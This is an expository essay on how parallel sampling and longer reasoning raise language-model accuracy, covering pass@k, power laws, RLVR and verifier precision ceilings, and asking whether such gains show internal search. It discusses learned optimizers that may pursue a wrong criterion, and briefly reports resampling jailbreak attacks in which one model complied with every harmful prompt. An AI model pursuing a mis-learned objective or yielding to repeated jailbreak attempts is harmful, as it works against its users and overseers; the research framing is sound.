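# What gains from parallel sampling and from longer reasoning show about search inside a language model

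## Two ways to spend computation, and what counts as internal search

Users of a trained large language model can spend more computation on a question in two basic ways. They can draw many answers and pick one, or they can let the model write at greater length before it commits to an answer. Both can raise accuracy in mathematics, programming and puzzles. Some people read the improvement as a sign that the model searches, meaning that it internally goes through several options and settles on the best. Whether they are right depends on how the model uses the extra computation and on what counts as search.

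### How a model produces an answer

Text goes into the network and comes out of it as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One run of the network is a forward pass: it takes in all the text so far and returns a score for every token in the vocabulary. A fixed formula converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. An ordinary program outside the network then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts the next forward pass. Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024), in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, a survey of methods for generating text, write the probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ as the product of these steps:

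$$p(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it in the answer.

The same prompt can yield different answers because of the random draw. Given identical text, the network returns the same probabilities (small numerical noise aside), but the draw can produce "multiply" the first time and "add" the second, and every later probability then depends on that word. A setting called temperature controls how much the draw matters by dividing the scores before they are converted to probabilities. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 1, the first has a probability of about 73% at temperature 1, 88% at 0.5, and 62% at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 100%, so repeated runs give the same answer and a second sample adds nothing.

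### One puzzle, solved both ways

In the number game Countdown, the player combines a set of numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, using each number once, to reach a target. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) includes a small example, making 10 from 2, 3 and 5. The solution is 2 + 3 + 5 = 10. A tempting mistake is 2 × 5 = 10, which leaves the 3 unused.

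With parallel sampling, the user sends this puzzle to the model several times, and the model can't use one answer in producing another. Four samples might give 2 × 5 + 3 = 13, 2 × 3 + 5 = 11, 2 × 5 − 3 = 7 and 2 + 3 + 5 = 10. A few lines of code can check the arithmetic and keep the last, which is the only correct answer. Countdown suits this method because checking an answer is trivial even when finding one is hard, as Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) point out in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*. In their version, which uses four numbers, the first move has 24 options (six pairs of numbers, four operations), the second has 12 and the third has 4, which makes 1,152 paths. A checker has to examine only the path it is given. Without such a checker, picking the right answer from the samples is a separate problem.

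The other method runs the model once and lets it write at length before answering. The text before the answer is the chain (short for chain of thought), and each token in it depends on all the earlier ones. In the worked solution to the small puzzle, the chain starts with 2 × 5 = 10, which leaves 3 and 10. It tries 3 + 10 = 13 and 10 − 3 = 7, marks both as failures and returns to the start. It then tries 2 × 3 = 6, which leads only to 11 and 1. After returning to the start again, it tries 2 + 3 = 5 and then 5 + 5 = 10, which solves the puzzle. A conventional search program produced this chain as a training example for a language model.

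The parallel gain is the rise in accuracy from drawing more independent answers and selecting one, and the sequential gain is the rise from letting one chain run longer. Papers define "sequential" slightly differently. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026), sequential scaling extends a single chain, for instance by appending words that prompt the model to continue. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses the term for a series of full attempts, each written with earlier attempts, or a summary of them, in view. Under both definitions, later text can build on earlier text, whereas parallel samples cannot build on one another. Some methods combine the two. The prefix-consistency method, for example, draws parallel samples, cuts them off partway and has the model regenerate the rest to see which answers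 recur.

### Search as a process

Search here means generating candidates, evaluating them against a criterion, and choosing among them based on that evaluation. The Countdown trace shows all three steps, with partial sums as the candidates and the target as the criterion. *Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) breaks the process down further, into operations such as expanding a state, checking it against the goal, backtracking to an earlier state and pruning a branch that looks unpromising. Much good problem-solving involves no search. For example, the schoolbook method for a pair of linear equations eliminates one unknown and solves for the other, reaching the answer in several steps without generating and evaluating candidates.

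The best-known use of the idea in AI safety comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, who were concerned that training might produce a network that itself runs an optimization process. They count a system as an optimizer if it internally searches a space of possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Whether a system is an optimizer is therefore "a property of its internal structure", which they say its input-output behaviour cannot settle. Their example is a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle very reliably but does no searching itself, since its designer did that.

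Evan Hubinger explained the reason for this strict definition on the podcast AXRP. A model that searches for ways to achieve an objective and a model that only follows rules of thumb can produce identical results on everything in training, though they may act very differently on a new case. Under this definition, a rising accuracy curve is at best indirect evidence of internal search.

Abram Demski thought the definition too narrow, and his essay *Selection vs Control* splits optimization into two clusters. A selection process can instantiate any element of a space of options, gets feedback on each, and tries again; only the final output counts. A control process gets only one path. His example is a heat-seeking missile, which reads its sensors, adjusts its fins and either hits or misses. Its target is small only in comparison with the paths the missile could have taken but didn't. A chess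 program belongs to both clusters. It is a controller in the game, because every move is final, but it picks each move by evaluating many possible ones. Demski remarks that internal search is the best known method for building a very powerful controller. He also observes that a good search needs some control, since every evaluation uses computation and the search has to choose well what to examine next.

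Parallel sampling is close to pure selection. The pool contains complete answers, drawing one does not affect the quality of another, and only the choice among them matters. The checker makes that choice. A single chain looks like control from outside, because the model cannot erase a token and can only write that it is going back. The chain may or may not also contain selection, and the Countdown trace contains plenty. If a model wrote 2 + 3 + 5 = 10 at the first attempt, it would reach the same target with no visible search. We could not tell from the answer alone whether it had tried alternatives in its activations (the numbers that pass between the network's layers) or had simply learned that addition often works for small targets.

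### Three places where search could occur

The first place search can happen is in a loop outside the model. In *Tree of Thoughts* (2023), a program plays the Game of 24, a relative of Countdown, by prompting a language model for possible next steps and then prompting it to rate each one "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The program keeps the best five candidates at every step. The search as a whole is external because the program selects which candidates to keep, even though the model generates and rates them. Best-of-*n* sampling with a checker is a simpler case of the same arrangement.

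The second place is the written chain. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) built both kinds of search around one chess-playing model. In the external version, an AlphaZero-style tree-search program repeatedly calls the model to evaluate positions. For the internal version, they trained the model on search trees written out as text, so that it expands positions, evaluates them and carries the results back to the starting position in a single call, with no outside controller. In one example, the model's immediate ranking puts the wrong move first, but the written tree finds the only winning move. Gandhi and colleagues trained one model on messy search traces for Countdown and another on clean solutions alone. The first solved 51% of puzzles with new inputs, against 26% for the second. So a chain can contain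 a real search, at least when researchers have trained the model to write one. A general-purpose reasoning model has not had this specific training, so its chain may not contain a search.

The third place is the activations, where a model could in principle consider and discard candidates without writing them in the text. *What's the plan?* (2026) calls planning explicit if the representations of the plan are model outputs, and implicit if they are part of the hidden activations. Most work on implicit planning concerns something weaker than search. For example, a network may encode the rhyme word at the end of a line before it writes the line, which shows foresight about one word but doesn't show that the network compared several. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) finds that models preserve information about correct continuations they do not use. This is closer to search because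 it suggests more than one candidate, but it doesn't show that the model evaluates the candidates and chooses among them.

In internal search, the model generates, evaluates and chooses through its own computation in one run, whether in the written chain or in the activations. External search has the same three steps, but at least the choice is made outside the run. This definition is close to Schultz and colleagues' usage, and it is practical because work can move between the chain and the activations. Qin and colleagues trained a small model on Countdown traces with one intermediate step left out, guessing that the network could do that step without writing it down. It performed better than the model that wrote out everything. If the definition counted only silent steps, the amount of internal search would depend on how much of the work the training data spelled out.

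There are two reasonable objections to counting the chain. The first is that the chain is output. A random draw picks each token and a program outside the network feeds it back in, so one could say that the search happens on a notepad and not in the network. This objection is mostly about where to draw a line, and drawing it elsewhere changes no prediction. The second, more serious objection is that the words may not describe the computation. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper against calling such text "thinking", warn that the label encourages readers to believe the text shows how the model works. According to *Beyond Semantics* (2025), intermediate tokens do seem to improve performance, but the evidence that they correspond to internal computations is only circumstantial. If the second objection holds, a chain that reads "that fails, go back" may only imitate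 backtracking, with the failed attempt having no influence on what came next. We can still count the chain as a possible place for search without assuming that its text describes the computation accurately.

### Why it matters whether a model searches

Some arguments about AI safety divide systems into tools and agents, and treat internal planning or search as one mark of an agent. The essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* includes a standard example of a tool, Google Maps, which works out a route and displays it for the user to take or leave. It does not act to maximize anything and has no reason to trick anyone. In a forum thread, *why not tool ai*, one participant suggested that Google Maps reports routes like a tool but searches for the best path like an agent, whereas the arcade game Pong runs no search. Another replied that "agent" was being used in two senses, for something that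 maximizes some function and for something that affects the outside world without being told to, and that only the second bears on safety.

For a route-finder that reply seems right, because its programmers chose what it minimizes and its search is harmless. The case for caring about search is stronger when training has produced the criterion and no one has inspected it. Hubinger's example on AXRP is a model that learns to solve mazes in which a green arrow always marks the exit. It may have learned to reach the exit or to reach the arrow, and only a new maze with the arrow somewhere else would show which. A capable search would optimize for the wrong criterion as effectively as the right one. Still, search is only a partial and disputed sign of agency. Hubinger and colleagues concede in a footnote that it may be neither necessary nor sufficient for the coherent objectives that worry them,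 and Demski thinks that a powerful controller could go badly wrong without internal search, though not by following an explicitly reasoned plan.

Internal search is also hard to observe. Finding an algorithm in a network's activations is slow, specialized work, while anyone with access to a model can plot its accuracy against the number of samples or the length of the chain. This makes a behavioural proxy appealing. *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) proposed one for game-playing networks. It characterized planning by behaviour rather than inner mechanism, and asked what one should say of a network that emulates a planner almost perfectly. One of its three behavioural marks was the ability to make good use of extra thinking time. The paper tested this on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle in which a wrong push can be irreversible. When the agent was held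 still for some extra steps at the start, it solved considerably more levels. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) repeats the test with up to five such steps and calls the improvement planning-like behaviour, because an agent capable of planning could use the time to refine its plan.

That ground supports one direction of the inference. If the agent plans, extra time should help. To get from the help back to the planning, one also needs to know how often extra time would help an agent that does not plan. The same goes for language models, and probability theory has a standard measure for it, the likelihood ratio:

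$$\frac{P(\text{gain}\mid\text{the model searches})}{P(\text{gain}\mid\text{the model does not search})}$$

The odds that a model searches internally, after we see a gain, are the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of how likely the gain is if the model searches to how likely it is if the model does not. Suppose the prior odds are even and 90% of searching models would show the gain. If 80% of other models would too, the ratio is 1.125 and the probability of search rises from 50% to about 53%, which hardly justifies the experiment. If only 10% of the others would, the ratio is 9 and the probability rises to 90%. The ratio may differ between parallel and sequential gains, so each needs its own estimate.

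## Coverage: what repeated sampling measures

Gains from parallel sampling are easier to analyse than gains from longer reasoning, because the samples are independent and elementary probability applies. Researchers usually measure these gains by coverage, or pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Coverage equals the accuracy a user would get if a perfect checker chose the answer, so no selector can do better with the same samples.

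### Definition and estimation

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability $p$ in a single sample. All $k$ samples fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^k$. For a benchmark of $M$ problems, coverage is the average of this quantity:

$$\text{pass@}k=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

Nobody knows the true $p_i$, so they have to be estimated from samples. The standard method comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, which introduced Codex, an OpenAI model for writing programs. One could draw $k$ programs per problem and check whether any of them passes the tests, but a single yes or no per problem makes a noisy estimate. Chen and colleagues instead drew a larger number $n$ (200, for $k$ up to 100), counted the $c$ correct ones, and computed for each problem

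$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The denominator counts the ways to pick $k$ samples out of $n$, and the numerator counts the ways to pick $k$ that are all wrong, so the fraction is the share of possible groups of $k$ that contain no correct answer. The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions approaches the true coverage.

Putting the observed success rate $c/n$ into $1-(1-p)^k$ gives an estimate that is too low on average. The formula flattens as $p$ rises, so overestimating $p$ raises the result by less than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it. For example, if one of 200 sampled programs is correct and $k=100$, exactly half of the possible groups of 100 contain the correct program, so the unbiased estimate is 50%, while the formula gives 39%.

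Now take three problems that a model solves with probabilities 0.5, 0.05 and 0.005.

| Samples | p = 0.5 | p = 0.05 | p = 0.005 | Coverage (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 5.0% | 0.5% | 18.5% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 40.1% | 4.9% | 48.3% |
| 100 | 100.0% | 99.4% | 39.4% | 79.6% |
| 1,000 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.3% | 99.8% |

If we plot the last column against the number of samples on a logarithmic axis, the curve is close to a straight line until it saturates. The first tenfold increase in samples adds 30 points and the next adds 31. The calculation contains no search, only repeated tries at three fixed probabilities, even though the curve looks like steady progress through harder and harder problems.

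The spread of probabilities is realistic. Codex wrote a passing program with probability 0.9 for a function that adds one to every number in a list, and with probability 0.005 for a function that unscrambles a string. Because of this spread, putting a benchmark's average accuracy into the formula overestimates coverage, as Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) warn in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*. In the example, the average of 0.185 would predict 87% coverage at ten samples, but the true figure is 48%.

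### The "Large Language Monkeys" experiments

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how coverage rises with more samples on five sets of tasks: grade-school word problems (GSM8K), harder mathematics problems (MATH), formal proofs, competitive programming, and real bug reports from GitHub. Two Llama 3 models produced 10,000 independent answers to every problem in the first four sets. A DeepSeek model made 250 attempts at each bug report, with each attempt being a long exchange between the model and a software framework. Its coverage rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250.

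Small models showed some of the sharpest increases in coverage. Pythia-160M solved 0.27% of the MATH problems on a single try, but its coverage rose to 57% with 10,000 samples. But in competitive programming, every Pythia model had zero coverage even after 10,000 attempts, which Brown and colleagues tentatively attributed to the small amount of code in the models' training data.

For proofs and programs, a proof checker or test suite can pick out the successes. For MATH word problems, coverage is measured against an answer key that a user would not have. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.44% at 10,000, or 126 of the 128 problems. Brown and colleagues also tried to select a final answer without the key, using majority vote and a reward model, a separate network that scores answers. Over the same range, the largest accuracy gain from any of these methods was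 from 40.50% to 41.41%. The gap between coverage and accuracy grew from about 42 points to 57.

Voting stalls because a correct answer that turns up three times in 10,000 samples will almost never be the most common one. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* shows that gains are also limited when a checker examines each answer separately but sometimes accepts wrong ones.

### Why the average follows a power law

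Brown and colleagues found that the formula $\log(\text{coverage})\approx ak^{b}$ fits most of their curves, though not all closely. Here $k$ is the number of samples, and $a$ and $b$ are negative constants fitted to each model and task. The negative logarithm of coverage therefore shrinks as a power of $k$. When coverage is high, it nearly equals the failure rate, so every tenfold increase in samples divides the failure rate by about the same factor.

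In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) asked why the average failure rate across problems follows a power law when the failure rate on any single problem, $(1-p)^k$, falls exponentially, which is much faster. Their data confirmed the exponential decline on individual problems.

The answer is in how the problems' difficulty is distributed. As a simple case, suppose that the success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average failure rate is then

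$$\int_0^1(1-p)^k\,dp=\frac{1}{k+1}$$

This average failure rate is 10% at 9 samples, 1% at 99 and 0.1% at 999, which is a power law, although the failure rate on each problem declines exponentially. After $k$ samples, the problems still unsolved are mostly those with $p$ below about $1/k$, so the average failure rate tracks the share of problems that are that hard. More generally, Schaeffer and colleagues prove that if the density of problems near $p=0$ is proportional to $p^{b-1}$ for a positive $b$, the negative logarithm of coverage falls as $k^{-b}$. They also prove the converse under mild conditions. An aggregate power law therefore requires a heavy tail of very hard problems, and the shape of that tail determines the exponent.

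They checked this on the Pythia models' answers to 128 MATH problems, and also on jailbreaking, where an attacker keeps varying a harmful request until a model complies. Both sets of success probabilities had the required tail, with the exception of Llama 3 8B's on jailbreaking. That model complied with all 159 harmful prompts within the attack budget, so there was no tail of very resistant prompts, and the attack's failure rate fell faster than any power law. The theory can also be used for forecasting. In tests on synthetic data, fitting the distribution of single-attempt success rates predicted the exponent with about a tenth of the error of fitting the curve directly.

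The smooth average can hide large differences between questions. Sarkar and Baichoo (2026), in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, plotted accuracy curves for individual MATH questions when a reward model picks the answer. The average rose smoothly, but the individual curves were spread over the whole range from 0 to 1.

### The curve adds nothing about how answers arise

The formula gives the entire coverage curve from each problem's single-sample success probability, so two systems with the same probabilities have the same curve, whatever goes on inside them. Once we know these probabilities, the gain from further samples is equally certain whether or not the model searches, so the likelihood ratio from the previous section is exactly 1.

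We can test this on systems whose workings we know. One is a guesser that ignores the question and picks uniformly from 2 possible answers for the first problem, 20 for the second and 200 for the third. Its success probabilities are 0.5, 0.05 and 0.005, which reproduce the table above exactly. A lookup table that stores all three correct answers gives the same results if a noisy channel lets the right entry through with those probabilities. A program that does search can also produce these numbers, if it has to stop after examining a random half, twentieth or two-hundredth of the options. Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, also gets coverage curves of the observed form from a statistical model based on memorization.

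If anything, a large gain from sampling is a sign of unreliability. A program that always searches until it finds the solution succeeds on the first try and gains nothing from a second. The size of the gain also depends on the sampling temperature, which can be changed without changing the network's weights. For one Codex model, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for a single sample and 0.8 for a hundred, since a higher temperature makes the samples more varied, which helps when only one has to succeed.

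A model's success rate on single runs could be evidence of search. If a model solves a new puzzle 30% of the time and the puzzle has a billion possible answers, blind guessing can't explain that rate, and search is one of the remaining explanations. The rise from 30% to 97% over ten samples adds no further support, because it follows from the 30% by arithmetic.

*Keep Guessing?* (Yona, Honovich and colleagues, 2024) measured how much coverage guessing achieves in practice, using the same 128 MATH problems as Brown and colleagues. Its guesser lists the most common answers in the benchmark's training set and submits the same list for every problem. With up to 1,000 guesses, it achieved higher coverage than every Pythia model did with the same number of samples. Llama-3-70B reached 97% coverage with 1,000 samples, while the guesser alone reached 73%. Ten Llama samples followed by 990 guesses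 reached 91%, so most of the model's advantage over guessing came from just ten samples. The comparison somewhat favors the guesser, because models often repeat answers and the guesser never does.

Yona and colleagues also read ten Pythia-12B solutions with correct final answers and found faulty reasoning in nine. In one, the model went from 10 = 4x to x = 5, and 5 happened to be the right answer. Faulty reasoning was much rarer in a better model on other problems. Brown and colleagues graded 105 chains of reasoning that had led Llama-3-8B-Instruct to correct GSM8K answers, and over 90% were valid. Coverage above the guesser's level shows that a model uses the question, but not that it compares candidate solutions.

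### What coverage does reveal

A correct answer in the pool proves that the model can produce it, so coverage is useful for finding which answers a model can give, including ones it almost never gives on the first try. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) treats coverage as the primary measure of a model's reasoning capacity.

Whether an answer is "within reach" depends on the sampling budget. The formula that converts scores into probabilities gives every token some chance, so with unlimited samples a model would eventually write any answer. When no correct answer appears, we learn only that $p$ is probably small. A problem with $p=0.001$ has a 77% chance of yielding no correct answer in 256 samples. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) therefore uses "effective" support to mean that correct solutions are common enough to turn up under a feasible budget, and notes that this also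 depends on the sampling settings. For example, many experiments exclude the least likely tokens at each step, which can make some answers impossible to sample.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

The most prominent use of coverage is in a dispute about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which has been central to training recent reasoning models. In RLVR, a model attempts a problem several times, a program marks the attempts, and an update makes the successful ones more likely. The dispute is over whether this teaches the model to solve problems it could not solve before or only makes it more likely to give answers it could already produce.

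Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested base models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning against versions trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The RLVR versions solved more problems with one or a few samples per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its RLVR version by about 9 points at 128 samples. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes sampling more efficient but adds no fundamentally new reasoning, and that it tends to narrow the range of problems a model can solve.

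Training can raise accuracy and lower coverage at once. For example, a model might have two strategies, one that solves nine problems out of ten and another that solves only the tenth. If it uses each half the time, its accuracy is 50% and its coverage at ten samples is 99.9%. If training makes it use the first strategy 99% of the time, accuracy rises to 89%, but coverage at ten samples drops to 91% because each sample now has only a 1% chance of solving the tenth problem.

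Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, states this mechanism as a theorem. In Liu's model, training only shifts probability among a fixed set of strategies, each with fixed success rates. If each strategy is the only way to solve some problems, every gain in single-sample accuracy makes some problem less likely to be solved. For the base model to overtake the trained one at large $k$, the hardest problems must be among those that become less likely to be solved. Liu proves that they are when they depend on strategies that are worse than average overall. If one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem, accuracy can rise without making any problem less likely to be solved. Liu says the theorem settles the dispute, but this seems too strong, because the model assumes that training can't improve a strategy or create a new one.

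Lucky guessing is a poor explanation for the overall pattern in which the base model catches up at large $k$. If guessing were the cause, the base model's coverage would be weak evidence about its reasoning. To check, Yue and colleagues read the chains behind correct answers to the GSM8K problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. The base model had at least one valid chain for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the much harder AIME 2024 competition, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. Their programming results show the same pattern, and a program is very unlikely to pass a whole test suite by luck. However, six competition problems are too few to support a more precise conclusion.

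Reading the chains also gives evidence about search that the curve can't. Yue and colleagues hand-selected correct base-model chains from 2,048 samples for each of the hardest AIME questions. These chains tended to be long and to include reflection on earlier steps, but this doesn't establish whether the reflection helped the model reach the answer.

The empirical replies from 2026 complicate the earlier results but don't overturn them. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, and found that ordinary RLVR made a non-trivial fraction of them solvable. As training continued, other problems dropped out of reach, which increasingly offset these gains. The first result calls for some caution, because a fresh set of 256 samples from the base model would also solve some of the problems it had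 missed (23% of those with a success probability of $p=0.001$ per attempt). *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting the problems that the base model solves but the trained model doesn't, because a rise in average accuracy can conceal them.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why ordinary training has trouble with problems at the edge. A common algorithm, GRPO, scores each attempt $i$ against its group:

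$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r+\epsilon}$$

$r_i$ is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the group's mean and standard deviation, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If every attempt fails, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. With $p=0.005$ and groups of eight, this happens in 96% of groups.

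Their remedy is to give the model a few worked solutions from a teacher, for problems just inside and just outside its ability, before the reinforcement learning begins. After three rounds, average coverage at 256 samples was 9.8 points higher than the base models', whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. This shows that training that includes reinforcement learning can extend the range of problems a model can solve, but it is weaker evidence that reinforcement learning does so by itself, because the new material came from the teacher. Yue and colleagues had already found that learning from a stronger model's solutions can expand coverage.

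Qu argues that the dispute has no general answer, because the outcome depends on what the base model can already do. A model may be able to do every step of a solution but almost never combine them. In Qu's experiments with small models on synthetic tasks, some models that had mastered every step did not improve under reinforcement learning, because complete solutions never appeared among their samples. After being given a modest number of worked examples that combined the steps, these models improved substantially under reinforcement learning. So a model with low coverage may still have the component skills, and it remains open whether a longer chain could combine them into answers that independent samples miss.

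## Choosing among samples, and the limit set by the verifier

Coverage counts a problem as solved if a correct answer is anywhere in the pool, but a user has to submit a single answer. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, therefore splits success into two factors:

$$P(\text{success})=P(\text{a correct candidate exists})\times P(\text{it is selected}\mid\text{it exists})$$

The first factor is coverage, which approaches 1 as the number of samples grows, on any problem the model ever solves. The second depends on the selector, the rule that picks one answer from the pool, and it can fall as the pool grows. This happened on the MATH problems in the Large Language Monkeys experiments, where the accuracy of voting levelled off while coverage kept rising. With the largest pools, voting picked a correct answer in only about 44% of the cases where the pool contained one.

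### Majority voting

Majority voting (also called self-consistency) selects the final answer that appears most often among the samples. As the number of samples grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches the probability that the model gives that answer, so the vote converges on the model's most probable answer, whether or not it is correct.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and gives each of two wrong answers 30% of the time. A vote among 101 samples picks the correct answer about 80% of the time, and a vote among 1,001 does so over 99.9% of the time. If the model instead gives the same wrong answer the other 60% of the time, the vote is right 40% of the time with one sample, 25% with 11 and 2% with 101, and its accuracy approaches zero as samples are added. Coverage is the same in both cases for any number of samples, because it doesn't depend on whether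 the wrong answers agree with one another.

Benchmarks contain both kinds of problem, so average accuracy can rise and then fall as samples are added. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time on half the problems and 45% of the time on the other half, and each problem has only one wrong answer. Average accuracy is 62.5% with one sample and about 68% with 11, but it drops to 58% with 101 and approaches 50% as the number grows. Voting needs only a few samples to get nearly all the easy problems right, but many more to get nearly all the hard ones wrong, because the correct answer trails only slightly on those. Iyengar credits Lingjiao Chen and colleagues with showing in 2024 that voting can behave this way when a benchmark mixes easy and hard questions.

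Voting also needs answers that can match. Two samples can both end in 12, but two essays or long programs will almost never be identical. Even in mathematics, the program that counts votes has to treat 1/2 and 0.5 as the same answer, or the vote splits. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, found that voting became significantly less accurate as this matching became less reliable.

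### Accepting and rejecting candidates

A verifier that checks each candidate separately can find a rare correct answer that would lose a vote. Unit tests do this for programs, and a language model can judge almost any kind of answer. Both sometimes reject correct answers and accept wrong ones.

Let $p$ be the probability that a sample is correct. The verifier accepts a correct sample with probability $\tau$, the true acceptance rate, and a wrong one with probability $f$, the false acceptance rate. A sample is both correct and accepted with probability $a=\tau p$. The overall probability that the verifier accepts a sample is $s=\tau p+f(1-p)$.

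Now draw $N$ independent samples and submit a random one of those that the verifier accepts. If it accepts none, the attempt fails. The verifier accepts at least one sample with probability $1-(1-s)^N$. Any accepted sample is correct with probability $a/s$, and picking at random among several doesn't change that. The probability of submitting a correct answer is therefore

$$S_N=\frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right)$$

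Here are the results for a verifier with $\tau=0.9$ and $f=0.05$, on a moderately hard problem and a very hard one.

| Samples | Coverage, p = 0.1 | Success, p = 0.1 | Coverage, p = 0.01 | Success, p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 65.1% | 51.0% | 9.6% | 7.0% |
| 100 | 100.0% | 66.7% | 63.4% | 15.3% |
| 1,000 | 100.0% | 66.7% | 100.0% | 15.4% |

Success never exceeds 67% on the first problem or about 15% on the second, although coverage approaches 100% on both. This limit, the precision ceiling, is $a/s$, the share of accepted answers that are correct.

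The ceiling is an application of Bayes' theorem. The odds that an accepted answer is correct are

$$\frac{a}{s-a}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{\tau}{f}$$

These are the odds that a single sample is correct, multiplied by the likelihood ratio of an acceptance, which is 18 for this verifier. On the moderately hard problem, odds of 1 to 9 become 2 to 1, or a 67% chance that the accepted answer is correct. On the very hard one, odds of 1 to 99 become 18 to 99, or 15%. The number of samples does not appear in the equation, because drawing more makes the verifier more likely to accept something but does not make an accepted answer more likely to be correct. Reaching 95% on the very hard problem would require a ratio of about 1,900, so a verifier that accepts 90% of correct answers could accept only about one wrong answer in 2,000.

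False rejections are usually less harmful because the user can draw more samples, but that isn't possible with only one attempt. Iyengar tested this on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software issues, using a language model to check proposed fixes. When the coding agent had one attempt per issue, discarding the fixes that the checker rejected lowered the share of resolved issues from 32.5% to 25.1%.

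A small experiment can fail to reveal the ceiling. Iyengar proves that with $N$ samples and a false-acceptance rate of $f$, false acceptances lower the success rate by at most $N$ times $f$. If $f$ is 0.001, the loss at ten samples is at most one percentage point, so the results would look almost the same as with no false acceptances. At 1,000 samples the bound is 100 points, so it no longer limits the loss. Extrapolating from small trials is therefore risky. In tests with a simulated verifier, Iyengar fitted a power law to 32 samples per problem and extended it to 8,192. Its predictions were off by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.9 for the success formula. With real test suites for competitive programming, the formula's advantage was only about 0.6 points.

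Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, reach the same ceiling by a different route. They treat verification as a way of turning the model's distribution of answers into one that contains only correct answers. If a user keeps drawing until the verifier accepts a sample, this takes $1/s$ draws on average, or 7.4 on the moderately hard problem above. When the method may depart from the model's own distribution as far as it needs to, their formula for the gap between the result and perfect accuracy is

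$$(1-p)\left(1-\frac{p(\tau-f)}{s}\right)$$

On the same problem this comes to exactly one third, which agrees with the 67% ceiling.

### Unit tests as verifiers

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), by Benedikt Stroebl, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, is the first full statement of this limit for language models. They studied HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks whose extended versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, have many more tests for each task. They used the original tests as the verifier and the extended tests as the standard of correctness, so a program that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones was a false positive.

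One task, for example, was to return only the positive numbers in a list. A model wrote a program that also cut off everything after the decimal point, turning 2.5 into 2, but it passed because the original tests used only whole numbers. Other false positives failed on unusual inputs, such as an empty list, or ran too slowly on large inputs.

Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. For many of the weaker models, a passing program was less likely to be correct than a single sample from GPT-4o, so no amount of resampling could bring them up to GPT-4o's level. Stroebl and colleagues note that much of the effect comes from a subset of tasks with poor tests.

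Iyengar's results are compatible with this, because Iyengar's false acceptance rate is the share of wrong programs that pass, whereas Stroebl and colleagues measure the share of passing programs that are wrong. On HumanEval+, the false acceptance rate was 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% for GPT-4o. If a weak model is right 10% of the time, a strong one is right 85% of the time, and every correct program passes, then at those rates 12% of the weak model's passing programs are wrong, compared with 5% of the strong model's, because the strong model writes far fewer wrong programs.

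The false acceptance rate therefore depends on the model as well as the tests, and must be remeasured whenever the model changes. Verifiers that give scores are easier to adjust. Iyengar compared two Llama models using 19 reward models and the same passing score for both. With 16 of the 19, the stronger Llama's wrong answers passed more often than the weaker one's. This difference disappeared when the passing score was set separately for each Llama so that 90% of its correct answers passed.

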